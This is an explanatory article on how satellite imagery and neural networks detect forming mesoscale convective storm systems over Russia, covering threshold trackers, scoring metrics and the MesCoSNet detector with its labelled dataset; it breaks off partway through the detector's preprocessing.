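# The 2026 AI detector of forming storm systems from MIPT and the Obukhov Institute

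## Mesoscale convective systems and how satellites see them

In March 2026 the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT) and the Obukhov Institute of Atmospheric Physics reported in the journal *Remote Sensing* on an AI that detects mesoscale convective systems (MCSs) in satellite images 15 to 30 minutes after they begin to form. An MCS is a group of thunderstorms organised into one system, typically 100 km or more across and lasting hours. These systems bring much of Russia's dangerous summer weather. In their first half hour they look little like the broad, cold cloud shields that meteorologists easily recognise in satellite images.

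### From single clouds to one system

Severe thunderstorms form when four conditions occur together: warm, moist air near the ground, an initial upward push, an unstable temperature profile and wind shear (a change of wind with height). Блинов, Чернокульский and colleagues (2025) list these conditions in *Обнаружение градоопасных состояний атмосферы с помощью машинного обучения на полях метеовеличин*, a set of slides on recognising hail weather with machine learning.

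Instability needs some explanation. Rising air expands and cools, by about 10 °C per kilometre while it stays dry. Once its water vapour starts to condense, the condensation releases heat and the cooling slows, to perhaps 5 or 6 °C per kilometre in warm summer air. If the surrounding atmosphere gets colder with height faster than that, the rising air remains warmer and lighter than its surroundings and keeps accelerating upwards. Meteorologists measure the energy on offer as convective available potential energy (CAPE), the work that buoyancy can do on each kilogram of rising air:

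$$\mathrm{CAPE} = \int g\,\frac{T_{\text{parcel}} - T_{\text{env}}}{T_{\text{env}}}\,dz$$

Here $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, $T_{\text{parcel}}$ is the temperature of the rising air, and $T_{\text{env}}$ is the temperature of the surrounding air. The integral covers the heights at which the rising air is warmer than its surroundings. Air that stays 5 °C warmer than surroundings at 250 K (−23 °C) over a depth of 8 km gains about 1,570 joules per kilogram. If all of that energy went into upward motion, the updraught would reach $\sqrt{2 \times \mathrm{CAPE}}$, or 56 metres per second. Real updraughts are much slower because they mix with drier air and carry the weight of their own water.

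Even very unstable air may not rise all afternoon if a layer of warmer air lies on top of it. A cold front, a hillside or a sea breeze has to force it through. What happens next depends largely on wind shear, the change in wind with height. A thunderstorm in nearly calm air usually lasts less than an hour, because its rain falls back through the updraught and stops it. In strong shear, the storm leans over and the rain falls beside the updraught.

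The rain also causes separate storms to merge. Some of it evaporates as it falls and cools the air, and this heavy, cold air spreads along the ground in a shallow pool. The edge of the pool wedges under the warm air ahead and lifts it, which starts new cells next to the old ones. As this repeats, the cold pools join, and so do the anvils, the flat sheets of ice cloud at the storm tops. The mature system has a core or band of intense storms with a wide area of steadier rain around or behind it. The system begins to decay when the cold pool runs too far ahead and cuts the storms off from warm air, or when the system drifts into a more stable region. The storm cells weaken first, but their ice shield can linger for hours, thinning and warming, with little dangerous weather beneath it.

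Krinitskiy, Sprygin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards the Accurate Automatic Detection of Mesoscale Convective Systems*, define an MCS as an organised cluster of storm clouds whose rain area extends more than 100 km in at least one direction. They follow a 1980 classification in separating linear systems, such as squall lines, from roughly round ones. Most MCSs occur in the tropics, and those in the middle latitudes occur in the warm season. Some studies also require a minimum duration. *Modulation Effects of Atmospheric Environmental Conditions on Mesoscale Convective Systems* (2026), a study of tropical oceans, requires an MCS's cold cloud to cover more than 60,000 km² (a circle about 276 km wide) for six consecutive hours and its region of strong radar echoes to stay more than 100 km long for five.

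Hardly any storm system meets either definition 15 minutes after it starts. A small cluster of young storms becomes an MCS only if it grows, so marking the start of one requires finding the grown system and tracing it back through earlier images. An algorithm in live use has no later images. When it marks a young cluster as an MCS, it is in effect forecasting that the cluster will grow, unlike most of the others on the same image.

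### The damage in Russia

MCSs cause harm through squalls, hail, tornadoes and floods. Cold air rushing out of the storms produces squalls, sudden strong winds that can flatten forests. Powerful updraughts hold hailstones aloft while they grow. Tornadoes form mostly under supercells, storms with a rotating updraught. Heavy rain causes floods when storm cells pass over the same ground one after another.

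Chernokulsky, Krinitsky and colleagues (2019), in *Climatology of mesoscale convective systems in Russia obtained with convolutional neural networks*, put the Russian losses over the preceding ten years at several tens of billions of rubles and more than 200 deaths. The deadliest event of those years was the flash flood at Krymsk, a town near the Black Sea, which Krinitskiy and colleagues list among the country's most notable cases of hazardous convective weather. On the night of 6 to 7 July 2012, torrential rain over the surrounding hills flooded the town while most people slept, killing more than 170 people in the area and damaging thousands of homes. If the ten-year count includes the Krymsk flood, that flood accounts for most of the deaths.

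Wind causes damage over longer tracks. Krinitskiy and colleagues cite destructive linear storms in 2010, 2017 and 2021. Гриценко (2026) reported in *Нашли ветры в поле* on a Russian analysis of 41 storms that describes how long-lived squalls form, and on plans to map the probability of dangerous events by region.

Forecasters usually follow such storms with weather radar, because it measures the rain inside the cloud. But Russia's radar coverage has gaps. Its newer Doppler network began operating in the 2010s, and as of a 2023 paper by Krinitskiy and colleagues, it covered only part of western Russia. Over much of the country, satellites provide the only continuous view of a growing storm.

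### What a geostationary satellite measures

A geostationary satellite orbits 35,786 km above the equator, where one orbit takes as long as one rotation of the Earth, so it stays above one point and can image the same region every few minutes. Satellites in low polar orbits take sharper images but pass over a given place only a few times a day, too seldom to follow a storm that grows within an hour. Russia has a series of geostationary weather satellites called Elektro-L. In *Кадры мощного циклона над Москвой сделали спутники "Электро-Л" и "Арктика-М"* (2026), the newspaper Российская газета reported that a new one, launched from Baikonur in February 2026, had joined three others.

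Much of the research on European Russia uses the Meteosat satellites. The second-generation satellites carry SEVIRI, an imager with 12 spectral channels that scans the whole visible disc of the Earth every 15 minutes. One of them has also scanned Europe every 5 minutes. According to *Satellite imager studies of convective storms and their environment*, a collection of conference abstracts, the next imager has 16 channels and produces a full image every 10 minutes, with images of Europe planned every 2.5 minutes once a second satellite joins in 2026. Meteosat views Russia at a slant, towards the edge of the disc, so each pixel covers more ground there than at the equator. This affects the imaging of small clouds most.

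At night there is no sunlight to photograph by, so storm detection relies on infrared radiation, which clouds and ground emit at all hours. The imager measures how much radiation arrives at a given wavelength, and a formula converts the amount into a brightness temperature: the temperature that a perfect emitter would need in order to give off that much. For wavelength $\lambda$ and measured radiance $L_\lambda$ it is

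$$T_b = \frac{hc}{\lambda k \,\ln\!\left(1 + \dfrac{2hc^2}{\lambda^5 L_\lambda}\right)}$$

with $h$ Planck's constant, $c$ the speed of light and $k$ Boltzmann's constant. What that temperature belongs to depends on the wavelength.

The atmosphere is almost transparent near 10.8 micrometres. In this infrared window, the satellite measures the temperature of the ground where the sky is clear and of the cloud top where thick cloud covers the ground. Air in the lower atmosphere cools by roughly 6.5 °C per kilometre of altitude, so the temperature of a thick cloud's top can be used to estimate its height. A top at −55 °C over ground at 20 °C is about 11.5 km high. This method is unreliable for thin cloud, because radiation from the warm ground passes through it and makes the brightness temperature higher than the temperature of the ice.

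Near 6.25 micrometres, by contrast, water vapour absorbs strongly. Radiation from the ground never reaches the satellite in this water vapour channel, and what arrives over clear sky comes from vapour several kilometres up, where the air is cold. Detection methods use the two channels together by subtracting one from the other:

$$\mathrm{BTD} = T_b(6.25\ \mu\mathrm{m}) - T_b(10.8\ \mu\mathrm{m})$$

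On a clear summer afternoon, the window channel might read 290 K and the water vapour channel 240 K, a brightness temperature difference (BTD) of −50. As a cloud grows, its top rises through the vapour, leaving less of it above, and the two readings converge. A thick storm top at 215 K gives nearly the same value in both channels. If the top reaches the stratosphere, where air grows warmer with height, the small amount of vapour above the cloud is warmer than the cloud itself, and the difference can turn positive by a few degrees. In the Meteosat images that Krinitskiy and colleagues examined, most values lay between −60 and −10, but the experts looking for MCSs needed the narrow range from 0 to 5. The researchers stretched the scale in that range to make differences among storm tops easier to see.

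The difference also helps distinguish storm clouds from cirrus, the thin, high ice cloud that often accompanies fair weather. Cirrus can look fairly cold in the window channel, but it lets enough warm radiation through to keep the difference well below zero. An old anvil is harder to distinguish from an active storm because it may stay thick and cold, with a difference near zero, for some time after the storms beneath it have died.

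### Signs on the cloud top

The simplest automatic methods look for large areas colder than a set temperature. Experts also look at the patterns within the cold area, because the shape of the cloud top gives information about the updraught below. Krinitskiy and colleagues describe these patterns.

An overshooting top is a dome of cloud where the updraught has risen through the top of the anvil. On an infrared image it appears as a small, very cold spot, often only a few pixels wide at Meteosat's resolution, and on a daytime visible image as a bump with a shadow. Overshooting tops often indicate a rotating updraught, and studies have found a statistically significant link between them and severe weather.

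Cold rings and cold U or V shapes are larger. In a cold ring, a band of very cold cloud surrounds a warmer centre, while in a cold U or V the band is open on one side. The usual explanation is that the updraught throws out a plume of cloud particles that settles above the anvil. The plume is warmer than the ice beneath it and hides part of the cold surface from the satellite. Experts also look for the plume itself, a streak of cirrus above the anvil. Rings and U/V shapes usually belong to supercells and often appear on mature storms that later cause damage.

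All of these patterns form on an anvil, which a young system barely has. As a rough estimate, an updraught of 10 metres per second takes almost 17 minutes to lift air by 10 km, and an anvil spreading downwind at 20 metres per second takes another 83 minutes to extend 100 km. A system 15 to 30 minutes old is therefore likely to consist of a few separate towers with small caps of ice, and would rarely show rings or plumes.

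Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Segmentation of Convective Initiation Based on Spatio-Temporal Feature Joint Modeling*, describe the same difficulty for convective initiation, the moment a growing cloud becomes a storm. They write that the targets are fragmented, differ widely in size and are easy to confuse with other clouds on a single image. They attribute the high false alarm rate of earlier neural networks to poor use of how clouds change over time. This explanation is physically plausible, because a cloud top that rises at 5 metres per second climbs 4.5 km between two images taken 15 minutes apart and cools by about 29 °C, which few other clouds do. But at that interval, a storm appears on only one image in its first 15 minutes and two in its first 30, which leaves little time to observe a trend.

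Young convection still has recognisable features. *Identifying Cloud Regimes and Their Transitions Related to Extreme Precipitation Events* (2026) used a neural network without human labels to sort Meteosat's 10.8 micrometre images of the Alps. It found three main groups, each with distinct cloud-top properties: early convection, deep convection, and skies overcast with anvils. This is somewhat encouraging for early detection, but the network sorted whole scenes. Recognising a scene in which storms are starting is easier than predicting which of its clouds will become an MCS.

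### Hits, misses and false alarms

To score a detector, researchers compare its output with a list of real systems, which experts have usually drawn up by hand. A real system that the detector finds is a hit, and one that it overlooks is a miss. A detection with no real system behind it is a false alarm. Three ratios follow:

$$\mathrm{POD} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}$$

$$\mathrm{FAR} = \frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{hits} + \text{false alarms}}$$

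$$\mathrm{CSI} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses} + \text{false alarms}}$$

The probability of detection (POD), which computer scientists call recall or the true positive rate, is the share of real systems that the detector finds. The false alarm ratio (FAR) is the share of its detections that are wrong, and precision is one minus this ratio. Both missed systems and false detections lower the critical success index (CSI).

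Suppose that experts have marked 50 real systems, and that a detector reports 45, of which 36 are right. It has 36 hits, 14 misses and 9 false alarms. The POD is 36/50 = 0.72, the FAR is 9/45 = 0.20 and the CSI is 36/59 = 0.61. Neural networks attach a confidence to each detection, and the operator chooses how much confidence to demand. With a lower bar the same detector might report 70 systems and get 42 right. The POD then rises to 0.84, but the FAR doubles to 0.40 and the CSI drops to 0.54. A high POD quoted without the FAR is therefore worth little. When a paper gives only those two, the reader can recover the third score, provided both come from the same set of counts:

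$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{CSI}} = \frac{1}{\mathrm{POD}} + \frac{1}{1-\mathrm{FAR}} - 1$$

By design, none of the three scores counts the times the detector correctly reported nothing. Storms cover a small part of most images, so a program that never reported any would be right almost everywhere, and a score that counted those correct results would be useless.

Scores also depend on what counts as one case. Many studies score each image separately, so they count a long-lived system many times. A storm that lasts five hours appears on 20 images at 15-minute intervals. A detector that misses it on the first two and finds it on the other 18 has a POD of 0.90 for that storm, even though it detected the storm half an hour late. The detection delay, the time from the start of a system to the moment an algorithm marks it, has to be measured separately.

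Many detectors draw a rectangular box around each system. To decide whether a detection matches a real system, researchers compare its box with the one around the expert's label using intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. IoU runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for a perfect match, and a detection counts as a hit if its IoU reaches a threshold, often 0.5. If a predicted box of 100 by 100 km lies 20 km east of a true box of the same size, the two share 8,000 km² out of 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67 and the detection is a hit. For a young system in a box of 30 by 30 km, the same 20 km error leaves 300 km² shared out of 1,500. The IoU is then 0.2, so the predicted box counts as a false alarm and the real system as a miss. A fixed threshold therefore penalizes the same position error much more for small, new systems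 than for mature ones, even though a forecaster would probably be satisfied with either box.

Average precision summarizes a detector's performance across all confidence thresholds. Researchers rank the detections from most to least confident and record precision and recall after each one; the average precision is the area under the resulting curve. Suppose there are four real systems and five detections, which in ranked order are a hit, a hit, a false alarm, a hit and a false alarm. Each hit raises recall by 0.25. Precision is 1 at the first two hits and 0.75 at the third, and the missed system adds nothing, so the average precision is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.19, or about 0.69. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the average precisions for all the classes a detector distinguishes. Krinitskiy and colleagues used MCSs as the only class, so their mAP equals the average precision. mAP still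 depends on the IoU threshold, so values from two studies are comparable only if both used the same threshold on similar data.

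## Finding storm systems with temperature thresholds

Because storm tops are cold, a program can look for storm systems by marking every pixel whose brightness temperature is below a set limit and treating the marked areas as candidates. Fiolleau and Roca (2024), in *A database of deep convective systems*, trace this approach to the field campaigns of the 1980s. Most versions first detect candidate systems in each image, then track them from one image to the next.

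### From cold pixels to tracks

In the detection stage, the program joins neighbouring cold pixels into regions and discards the small ones, which would otherwise outnumber the rest. In an earlier conference paper, *Further Investigation on the TOOCAN Algorithm to Detect and Track Convective Systems*, Fiolleau and Roca counted cold regions on Meteosat images of West Africa from July 2006, using temperature limits between 200 and 235 K. Half the regions had fewer than 10 pixels, and half lasted less than about 75 minutes. A minimum size of 25 pixels, roughly 225 km² directly beneath the satellite, removed 60 to 70% of the regions but less than 10% of the cold cloud. This works well for studies of rainfall or climate but poorly for early detection, because a new MCS is also a small region.

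The tracking stage links regions that overlap on successive images. A cloud 200 km across moving at 50 km an hour still covers 69% of its old area an hour later, so it is easy to link. A young cloud 30 km across moving at the same speed no longer covers any of its old area after an hour. If images are taken every 15 minutes, it covers 49% of its old area on the next image, which is enough for a program that requires 25% overlap but slightly too little for one that requires 50%.

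Cloud growth also complicates tracking, because programs measure overlap as a fraction of different areas. By default, the tracker *TAMS* (Núñez Ocasio and Moon, 2024) divides the overlapping area by the area of the region in the current image. An earlier version divided it by the area of the smaller region. If a stationary round cloud doubles its radius between two images, the old region lies inside the new one, so the overlap is 100% of the smaller area but only 25% of the larger. The earlier version also moved each region at a typical storm speed before measuring the overlap, which helps with fast clouds but not with growing ones.

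Then there are splits and mergers. Two storms' anvils touch, and two regions become one; later the sheet tears and one region becomes several. ATRACKCS, an open-source tracker, handles this with a simple rule. In the version that MCSMIP, an international comparison of tracking methods, describes on its website, the program:

1. outlines regions at or below 241 K and discards those of 5,000 km² or less;
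2. widens the outlines slightly and merges any that then overlap;
3. discards regions without at least five pixels of rain at 4 mm an hour or more;
4. links regions on successive images if they overlap by at least 25%.

If several regions overlap the old one, the region with the largest overlap continues the track, and the others start new tracks if they meet the criteria. A piece that breaks off a six-hour-old system can therefore be recorded as a new system that is already large and cold. Anyone who uses such tracks to study how storms begin has to remove these cases first. ATRACKCS, unlike some trackers, does not label them.

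### One name, many definitions

Fiolleau and Roca found temperature limits ranging from 208 to 253 K in the literature. In 1980, Maddox used 241 K to outline the cold shields of mesoscale convective complexes, the largest and roundest MCSs, over the central United States. In 1987, Williams and Houze used 213 K and kept regions larger than 5,000 km². The colder limit picks out the tallest parts of a storm, while the warmer one includes most of the anvil.

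Maddox's type of system, the *mesoscale convective complex*, must also meet requirements for size, duration and shape. According to the Glossary of Meteorology, the cloud at or below −32 °C (241 K) must cover at least 100,000 km², and an inner region at or below −52 °C must cover at least 50,000 km². Both conditions must hold for six hours. At its largest, the cloud shield must be nearly round, with its short axis at least 0.7 times its long axis. By this definition, the system starts when both areas first reach the required size, so a cloud shield of 90,000 km² does not yet count.

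Small changes to a warm threshold matter little. Fiolleau and Roca cite a 1992 study of several tropical regions in which thresholds between 240 and 255 K gave clouds of much the same size. Lowering the threshold from 241 to 213 K matters more. It also delays detection, because a cloud top rising at 5 metres per second needs about 14 minutes to cool that much.

Studies that use the same program can still define storm systems differently. *Toward Actionable Predictability of Tropical Mesoscale Convective Systems through Large-scale Recurrent Environments* (2026) uses an ATRACKCS dataset for northern South America with a limit of 225 K, a minimum area of 2,000 km², 50% overlap and a duration of six hours. Compared with the settings above, these include smaller clouds but require them to be colder and to overlap more between images.

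The satellite's viewing angle also complicates the use of temperature thresholds over Russia. Fiolleau and Roca compared pairs of satellites looking at the same cold clouds and found that the measured temperatures differed by up to about 5 K when the viewing angles differed by 50 degrees. They corrected for this before tracking storm systems. Meteosat views Russia at a slant, which tends to make clouds look colder, so an uncorrected threshold would probably mark somewhat more cloud there than near the equator.

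Second, temperature alone works less well outside the tropics. Fronts and large cyclones also produce wide, cold, long-lived clouds, and a program that uses only temperature counts many of them as MCSs. Feng, Prein and colleagues (2025) therefore added rain to their definition in *Mesoscale Convective Systems Tracking Method Intercomparison (MCSMIP)*. The *27-Year Dataset of European Warm-Season Mesoscale Convective Systems*, which extends east to 40°E and so includes Moscow, tracks areas of rain instead of cold cloud. It also uses the stability of the air to separate storms from frontal rain. Its uncertainty is greater north of 60°N, where the satellite rain data are weaker.

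### Growing systems from cold seeds

A single threshold also cannot separate storms whose anvils touch unless it is set colder, and then it cuts off the anvils and misses the weaker storms. The 1997 *detect and spread* method uses several thresholds. It finds the coldest cores first, then expands each one outwards into the warmer cloud around it.

TOOCAN, the tracker that Fiolleau and Roca developed, does this in time as well as in space. It stacks successive images into a block with longitude, latitude and time as its three dimensions, so that a storm system becomes one solid object in the block. Detection and tracking then happen together. *A Deep Convective Systems Database*, the manuscript of their 2024 paper, gives the steps:

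1. Find the seeds, which are connected volumes colder than 190 K that last at least three images (an hour and a half at 30-minute intervals) and cover more than 625 km² on each.
2. Expand every seed into the adjoining cloud up to a limit 2 K warmer. Each pixel can pass its label to its eight neighbours on the same image and to the same position on the images before and after.
3. Search again at 192 K for seeds that were too warm to qualify the first time, and expand all the seeds by another 2 K.
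4. Repeat up to 235 K, until every pixel below that temperature belongs to a system.

The next pixel must also be no more than 1 K colder than the one already labelled, which stops a system from expanding into a neighbour's core.

The conference paper shows the difference on a group of storms near Niamey, Niger, on 11 September 2006. A single limit of 205 K gave four regions, a limit of 220 K gave two, and at 235 K everything merged into one. TOOCAN found five systems at the first stage, six at the second and seven at the last. Fiolleau and Roca judged the seven to be closer to what a human analyst would draw, but they did not test this against human drawings.

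TOOCAN is interesting for the study of young storms because it expands its labels through time. The seed usually lies in the system's most vigorous period, and the label spreads back from it, image by image, into the smaller and warmer cloud from which the system grew. *An Algorithm for the Detection and Tracking of Tropical Mesoscale Convective Systems* (Fiolleau and Roca, 2013) reported that TOOCAN picked up systems earlier in their lives than an overlap tracker did and followed them further into their decay. This means that TOOCAN's first label falls on an earlier image in the archive. The program processes images in blocks of 15 days, and it can label a storm's first image only because it also has the later ones.

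### Ten trackers on the same images

Feng and colleagues tested how much the choice of tracking method affects which storms are found. They ran ten trackers on the same hourly satellite data from two periods of about 40 days, one in 2016 and one in 2020. Each tracker outlined and linked clouds differently, but all then applied the same definition of an MCS. The cloud below 241 K had to cover at least 40,000 km² for four hours and contain a spot below 225 K at least once. The heaviest rain inside it had to stay at 10 mm an hour or more throughout those four hours, and the total rainfall also had to reach a minimum.

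The trackers' estimates of how often MCSs occurred at a given place still differed by a factor of up to three. Over tropical oceans, MCSs produced about 60% or more of all rain according to four trackers, but 40% or less according to two others. The number of separate systems varied so much between trackers that Feng and colleagues advise against using it to judge weather models.

They attribute the disagreement mainly to how each tracker divides large clouds. TOOCAN and two others split a broad cloud sheet into several systems, some of which are then too small or too brief to count. Simpler trackers keep the sheet whole, so it counts as one system. MOAAP, one of the three that split clouds, detects overshooting tops and treats two as separate systems only if they are at least 225 km apart, the diameter of a round cloud of 40,000 km², according to MCSMIP. Prein, Feng and colleagues (2024),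 in *Km-scale simulations of mesoscale convective systems over South America*, had reached a similar conclusion with six trackers and also attributed the disagreement to the treatment of splits and mergers.

Feng and colleagues could not determine which tracker was right because no global set of reference tracks existed for those periods, so they described how the trackers differed and did not rank them. *Toward Actionable Predictability* overstates the result by citing the comparison as proof that ATRACKCS correctly represents important features of storms. The comparison shows that ATRACKCS finds MCSs more often than the average tracker, and that the systems it finds are smaller and shorter-lived.

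The most important result for early detection is that trackers differ on when tropical MCSs over land most often begin. In four trackers, including TOOCAN, the peak is at around 13:00 local time, and in four others it is about three hours later. Feng and colleagues think this may be partly because the later group detects a system only when it reaches 40,000 km², while the earlier group tracks it from the first deep cloud. One tracker in the later group, MCSMIP's *KFyAO*, does require candidates to have that area from the outset. Another is a neural network trained on the output of a tracker from the earlier group, so training on early labels was not enough to produce early start times.

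### How late a size rule is

A simple example shows where the hours go. Take a round cloud whose cold part grows outwards at $v = 30$ km an hour, starting from zero when the top first passes the temperature limit. After a time $t$ its area is

$$A = \pi (vt)^2, \qquad\text{so it reaches a given area at}\qquad t = \frac{1}{v}\sqrt{\frac{A}{\pi}}$$

An area of 5,000 km² requires a radius of 39.9 km, which takes 80 minutes to reach. The table gives the same calculation for several definitions. Its last column adds the required duration, because a program working live cannot confirm that a system lasts six hours until six hours have passed. The tropical-ocean study, *Modulation Effects of Atmospheric Environmental Conditions on Mesoscale Convective Systems*, starts from cores below 225 K and extends them to 241 K.

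| Definition | Minimum area | Example cloud reaches it after | Required duration | Earliest live confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATRACKCS, northern South America | 2,000 km² | 50 min | 6 h | 6 h 50 min |
| Williams and Houze (1987) | 5,000 km² | 1 h 20 min | – | – |
| Feng and colleagues | 40,000 km² | 3 h 46 min | 4 h | 7 h 46 min |
| Tropical-ocean study | 60,000 km² | 4 h 36 min | 6 h | 10 h 36 min |
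| Maddox (1980) | 100,000 km² | 5 h 57 min | 6 h | 11 h 57 min |

The times in the third column are calculated for an example cloud, not measured. Real clouds grow unevenly, the definitions use different temperature limits, and most have extra conditions that the table leaves out. At half the growth rate, every time in the column would double. Still, the example is probably roughly right for the tropics. The cloud takes 3 hours and 10 minutes to grow from 1,000 to 40,000 km², about the same as the gap between the two groups of trackers.

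The interval between images adds to the delay. The example cloud passes 5,000 km² at 80 minutes. If the first image coincides with the cloud's start, a program detects this at 90 minutes with 15-minute images and at 120 minutes with hourly ones. Linking the cloud from one image to the next can fail for longer. The cloud's radius is proportional to its age, so its area on the first image after the start is 25% of its area on the second. The figure is 44% for the next pair of images and 56% for the pair after that. A tracker that requires an overlap of 50% of the larger area therefore makes its first link on the fourth image after the start, which comes after one hour with 15-minute images and four hours with hourly ones.

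The example cloud covers 177 km² at 15 minutes and 707 km² at 30 minutes. To recognise it that early, a threshold method would need a minimum area of a few hundred square kilometres and no duration rule. Such low limits are possible. *MAG-Net* (2026), a study of storm forecasting, tracks cold clouds from 200 km² upwards to sort them by stage of life. But these are cold clouds of every kind, and judging by the West African counts, many would probably vanish within the hour. A program that called each of them a forming MCS would have a high probability of detection but also a very high false alarm ratio. Area and duration rules reduce false alarms by delaying detection until a cloud has grown large enough and lasted long enough.

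### What the simple rules do well

The wait is not a problem in archive studies, because a tracker can go back and label a grown system from its beginning. For TOOCAN, the MCSMIP intercomparison counted any system that met the criteria as an MCS for its whole life, from initiation to dissipation. The European dataset likewise stores the full track separately from the mature phase, which it defines as at least four consecutive hours above 3,500 km². *Dynamics of East Atlantic seed vortex populations in global km-scale models* (2026) identifies storms from 1,000 km² and then selects those that pass 40,000 km². But it keeps only the images in which the cloud exceeds 15,000 km², so its MCS tracks lose their earliest part.

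Threshold methods also need no labelled examples. Neural detectors of the kind used on Russian data learn from systems that experts have marked by hand, which takes time and makes the labels depend on the experts' judgement. A threshold rule takes only a few lines of code, and anyone with the same images and code can repeat the result. If the rule misses a storm, the reason is usually easy to find, such as a cloud top that was 2 K too warm or an area that was 300 km² too small.

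The methods can also be robust to temperature errors. Fiolleau and Roca ran TOOCAN 134 times on four months of images, each time shifting the temperatures by a random error, typically 1.5 K. The resulting uncertainty in the number of systems was about 0.5% for those lasting less than five hours and 1.4% for those lasting more than 20. Missing images affected the counts more. Removing three hours of images every evening inflated the count of systems lasting longer than ten hours by about 20%, and removing four hours inflated it by over 80%. With these limits in mind, they applied a single procedure to nine years of tropical images and found 15 million storm systems of all sizes, far more than experts could mark by hand.

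Forecasters also use overlap tracking. Brazil's weather forecasting centre runs a tracker called ForTraCC for nowcasting, according to Núñez Ocasio and Moon. A live tracker like this can follow a storm and measure how fast it grows, but only once the cloud passes the minimum size.

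## The labelled images and the 2023 detector MesCoSNet

Threshold methods need someone to choose a temperature, an area and a duration, whereas a neural network can learn what storm systems look like from examples that experts have labelled. Russia had few such examples in 2019, when Chernokulsky and colleagues presented a project of the Obukhov Institute and its partners at a European conference on severe storms.

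They wanted a climatology, a record of where and when MCSs occur, because Russia had no comprehensive one. A 2012 study had covered 214 systems around Moscow in the early 1990s. Two more studies came out after the project began. The first, in 2020, covered 30 long-lived systems over a wider area, and the second, in 2023, covered 128 storms linked to severe winds or tornadoes. Krinitskiy and colleagues point out that such studies started from lists of damaging weather, so they may have favoured the strongest systems.

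The 2019 project began with several dozen well-known storms from 2012 to 2018 over European Russia, the Urals and West Siberia. The researchers checked them against radar, collected the Meteosat images taken every 15 minutes, and trained a convolutional neural network on them. Such a network slides small filters over an image, first to detect simple patterns such as edges and then to combine these into larger shapes. The group focused on mesoscale convective complexes and supercells and left out squall lines. They reported first results in a conference abstract but gave no scores.

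Krinitskiy and colleagues published the full results four years later, in 2023. The six authors worked at the Shirshov Institute of Oceanology, MIPT, the Obukhov Institute and several other institutions, and the same Russian Science Foundation grant supported them. They still wanted to know how often MCSs occur, and did not design the network as a warning system. They accepted that it would be unreliable on some individual images as long as the overall frequency was about right.

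### How the experts labelled storms

Few people can recognise an MCS on an infrared image, so the group had to rely on a small number of specialists to label its training images. Researchers can hire large numbers of people online to label photographs of everyday objects such as cats or cars.

To save time, the specialists first looked for reports of strong wind, extreme rain or fallen trees in news media and weather station records. They then checked satellite images from that time for a storm system in or around that place. When they found one, they drew an ellipse around it. They followed the system back to its beginning and forward to its end, marking it on each image. If it split, the part that seemed to continue its path kept the track, and the others started new ones. If two systems merged, the more developed one kept its track.

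The group wrote its own labelling program, GeoAnnotateAssisted, because ordinary tools could not process satellite data, draw ellipses or store labels by geographical position. An earlier version sometimes took several minutes to prepare an image on a slow computer, so the group moved that work to a server. The program shows the 10.8 micrometre channel, the 6.25 micrometre channel or the difference between them. It colours the areas where an MCS is likely and leaves the rest grey. In the 10.8 micrometre channel, colour begins at −33 °C, close to Maddox's limit for the outer cloud shield. The experts therefore used temperature thresholds too, but only as a guide to where to look.

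The server can also run the finished detector, MesCoSNet, on a new image and suggest labels, which the expert accepts, rejects or adjusts. The program can also suggest which labels on successive images belong to the same storm. This should make labelling faster, but an expert who mainly checks suggestions may miss the same storms as the network, and a network trained on the resulting labels would learn to miss them too. Krinitskiy and colleagues do not report how many labels, if any, began as suggestions, or how closely two experts agreed when they marked the same image. That agreement would help show how well any detector could be expected to match the labels.

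Labelling remained a problem. In the lecture slides *Машинное обучение и глубокое обучение в науках об атмосфере, океане и климате* (2024), Mikhail Krinitskiy, who heads MIPT's laboratory for machine learning in the Earth sciences, listed small training sets, expensive labels and dependence on expert opinion among the field's difficulties.

### The dataset

The group published the labels on GitHub as DaMesCoS-ETR, a dataset that covers the European part of Russia. Each label marks one storm system on one image, and a track links the labels of the same system over time.

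| Property | DaMesCoS-ETR |
|---|---|
| Years | 2012 and 2014–2020 |
| Tracks | 205 |
| Labels | 3,785 |
| Images with at least one label | 1,759 |
| Labels of mesoscale convective complexes | 2,053 (54%) |
| Labels of supercells | 328 (9%) |
| Labels of other, smaller convective storms | 1,404 (37%) |
| Labels with a cold ring or cold U/V shape | 826 (22%) |
| Lifetime, mean and median | 3.9 h and 2.75 h |
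| Path length, mean and median | 300 km and 175 km |
| Speed, mean and median | 71.4 and 70.8 km/h |

At 15-minute intervals, 1,759 images amount to only about 18 days of continuous observation. There are also far fewer storms than labels, because each track contributes about 18 similar views of the same storm.

Krinitskiy and colleagues acknowledge that starting from news and damage reports probably biased the dataset towards populated areas, where people notice storms, and towards the most violent systems. They had criticised earlier studies for the second bias. Looking at the area around each reported storm would have reduced it, but a weak system that formed over empty forest on an otherwise quiet day had little chance of entering the dataset.

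The lifetimes puzzled one of the two peer reviewers, whose reports the journal published alongside the paper by Krinitskiy and colleagues. The manuscript cited Maddox's requirement that a mesoscale convective complex last six hours, but its graph showed many lifetimes much shorter than that. The published paper presents Maddox's rule as the classic definition, but adds that other researchers have relaxed it and that recent work relies more on patterns such as overshooting tops and cold rings. The dataset also includes smaller storms, to which the six-hour rule does not apply. This explains the short lifetimes fairly well, but it means the labels depend heavily on the judgement of whoever draws the ellipses.

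### From satellite image to boxes

MesCoSNet closely follows RetinaNet, a general object detector that Lin, Goyal and colleagues developed for photographs at Facebook and described in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (2017). RetinaNet is also widely used on aerial and satellite images, according to the review *A comprehensive overview of deep learning models for object detection from videos/images* (2026). MesCoSNet processes each satellite image in five steps.

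**1. Prepare three input layers.** The network takes the two infrared channels and their difference, the BTD, in place of the red, green and blue of a photograph. It first rescales each channel to run from 0 to 1, with cold cloud bright:

$$x = 1 - \frac{T_b - T_{\min}}{T_{\max} - T_{\min}}$$

The limits are 200 and 320 K for the 10.8 micrometre channel, so ground at 290 K gets a value of 0.25 and a storm top at 215 K gets 0.875. The limits for the water vapour channel are 205 and 260 K.

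To stretch the top of the BTD scale, the program first converts the range from −80 to 5.5 into a number $b$ between 0 and 1, and then applies a logarithm. Apart from a safeguard against invalid values, the formula amounts to

$$\tilde{b} = \frac{\ln(1 - b + 0.001)}{\ln 0.001}$$

On a linear scale, the differences between 0 and 5 would occupy 6% of the range. After this step they occupy about 33%.

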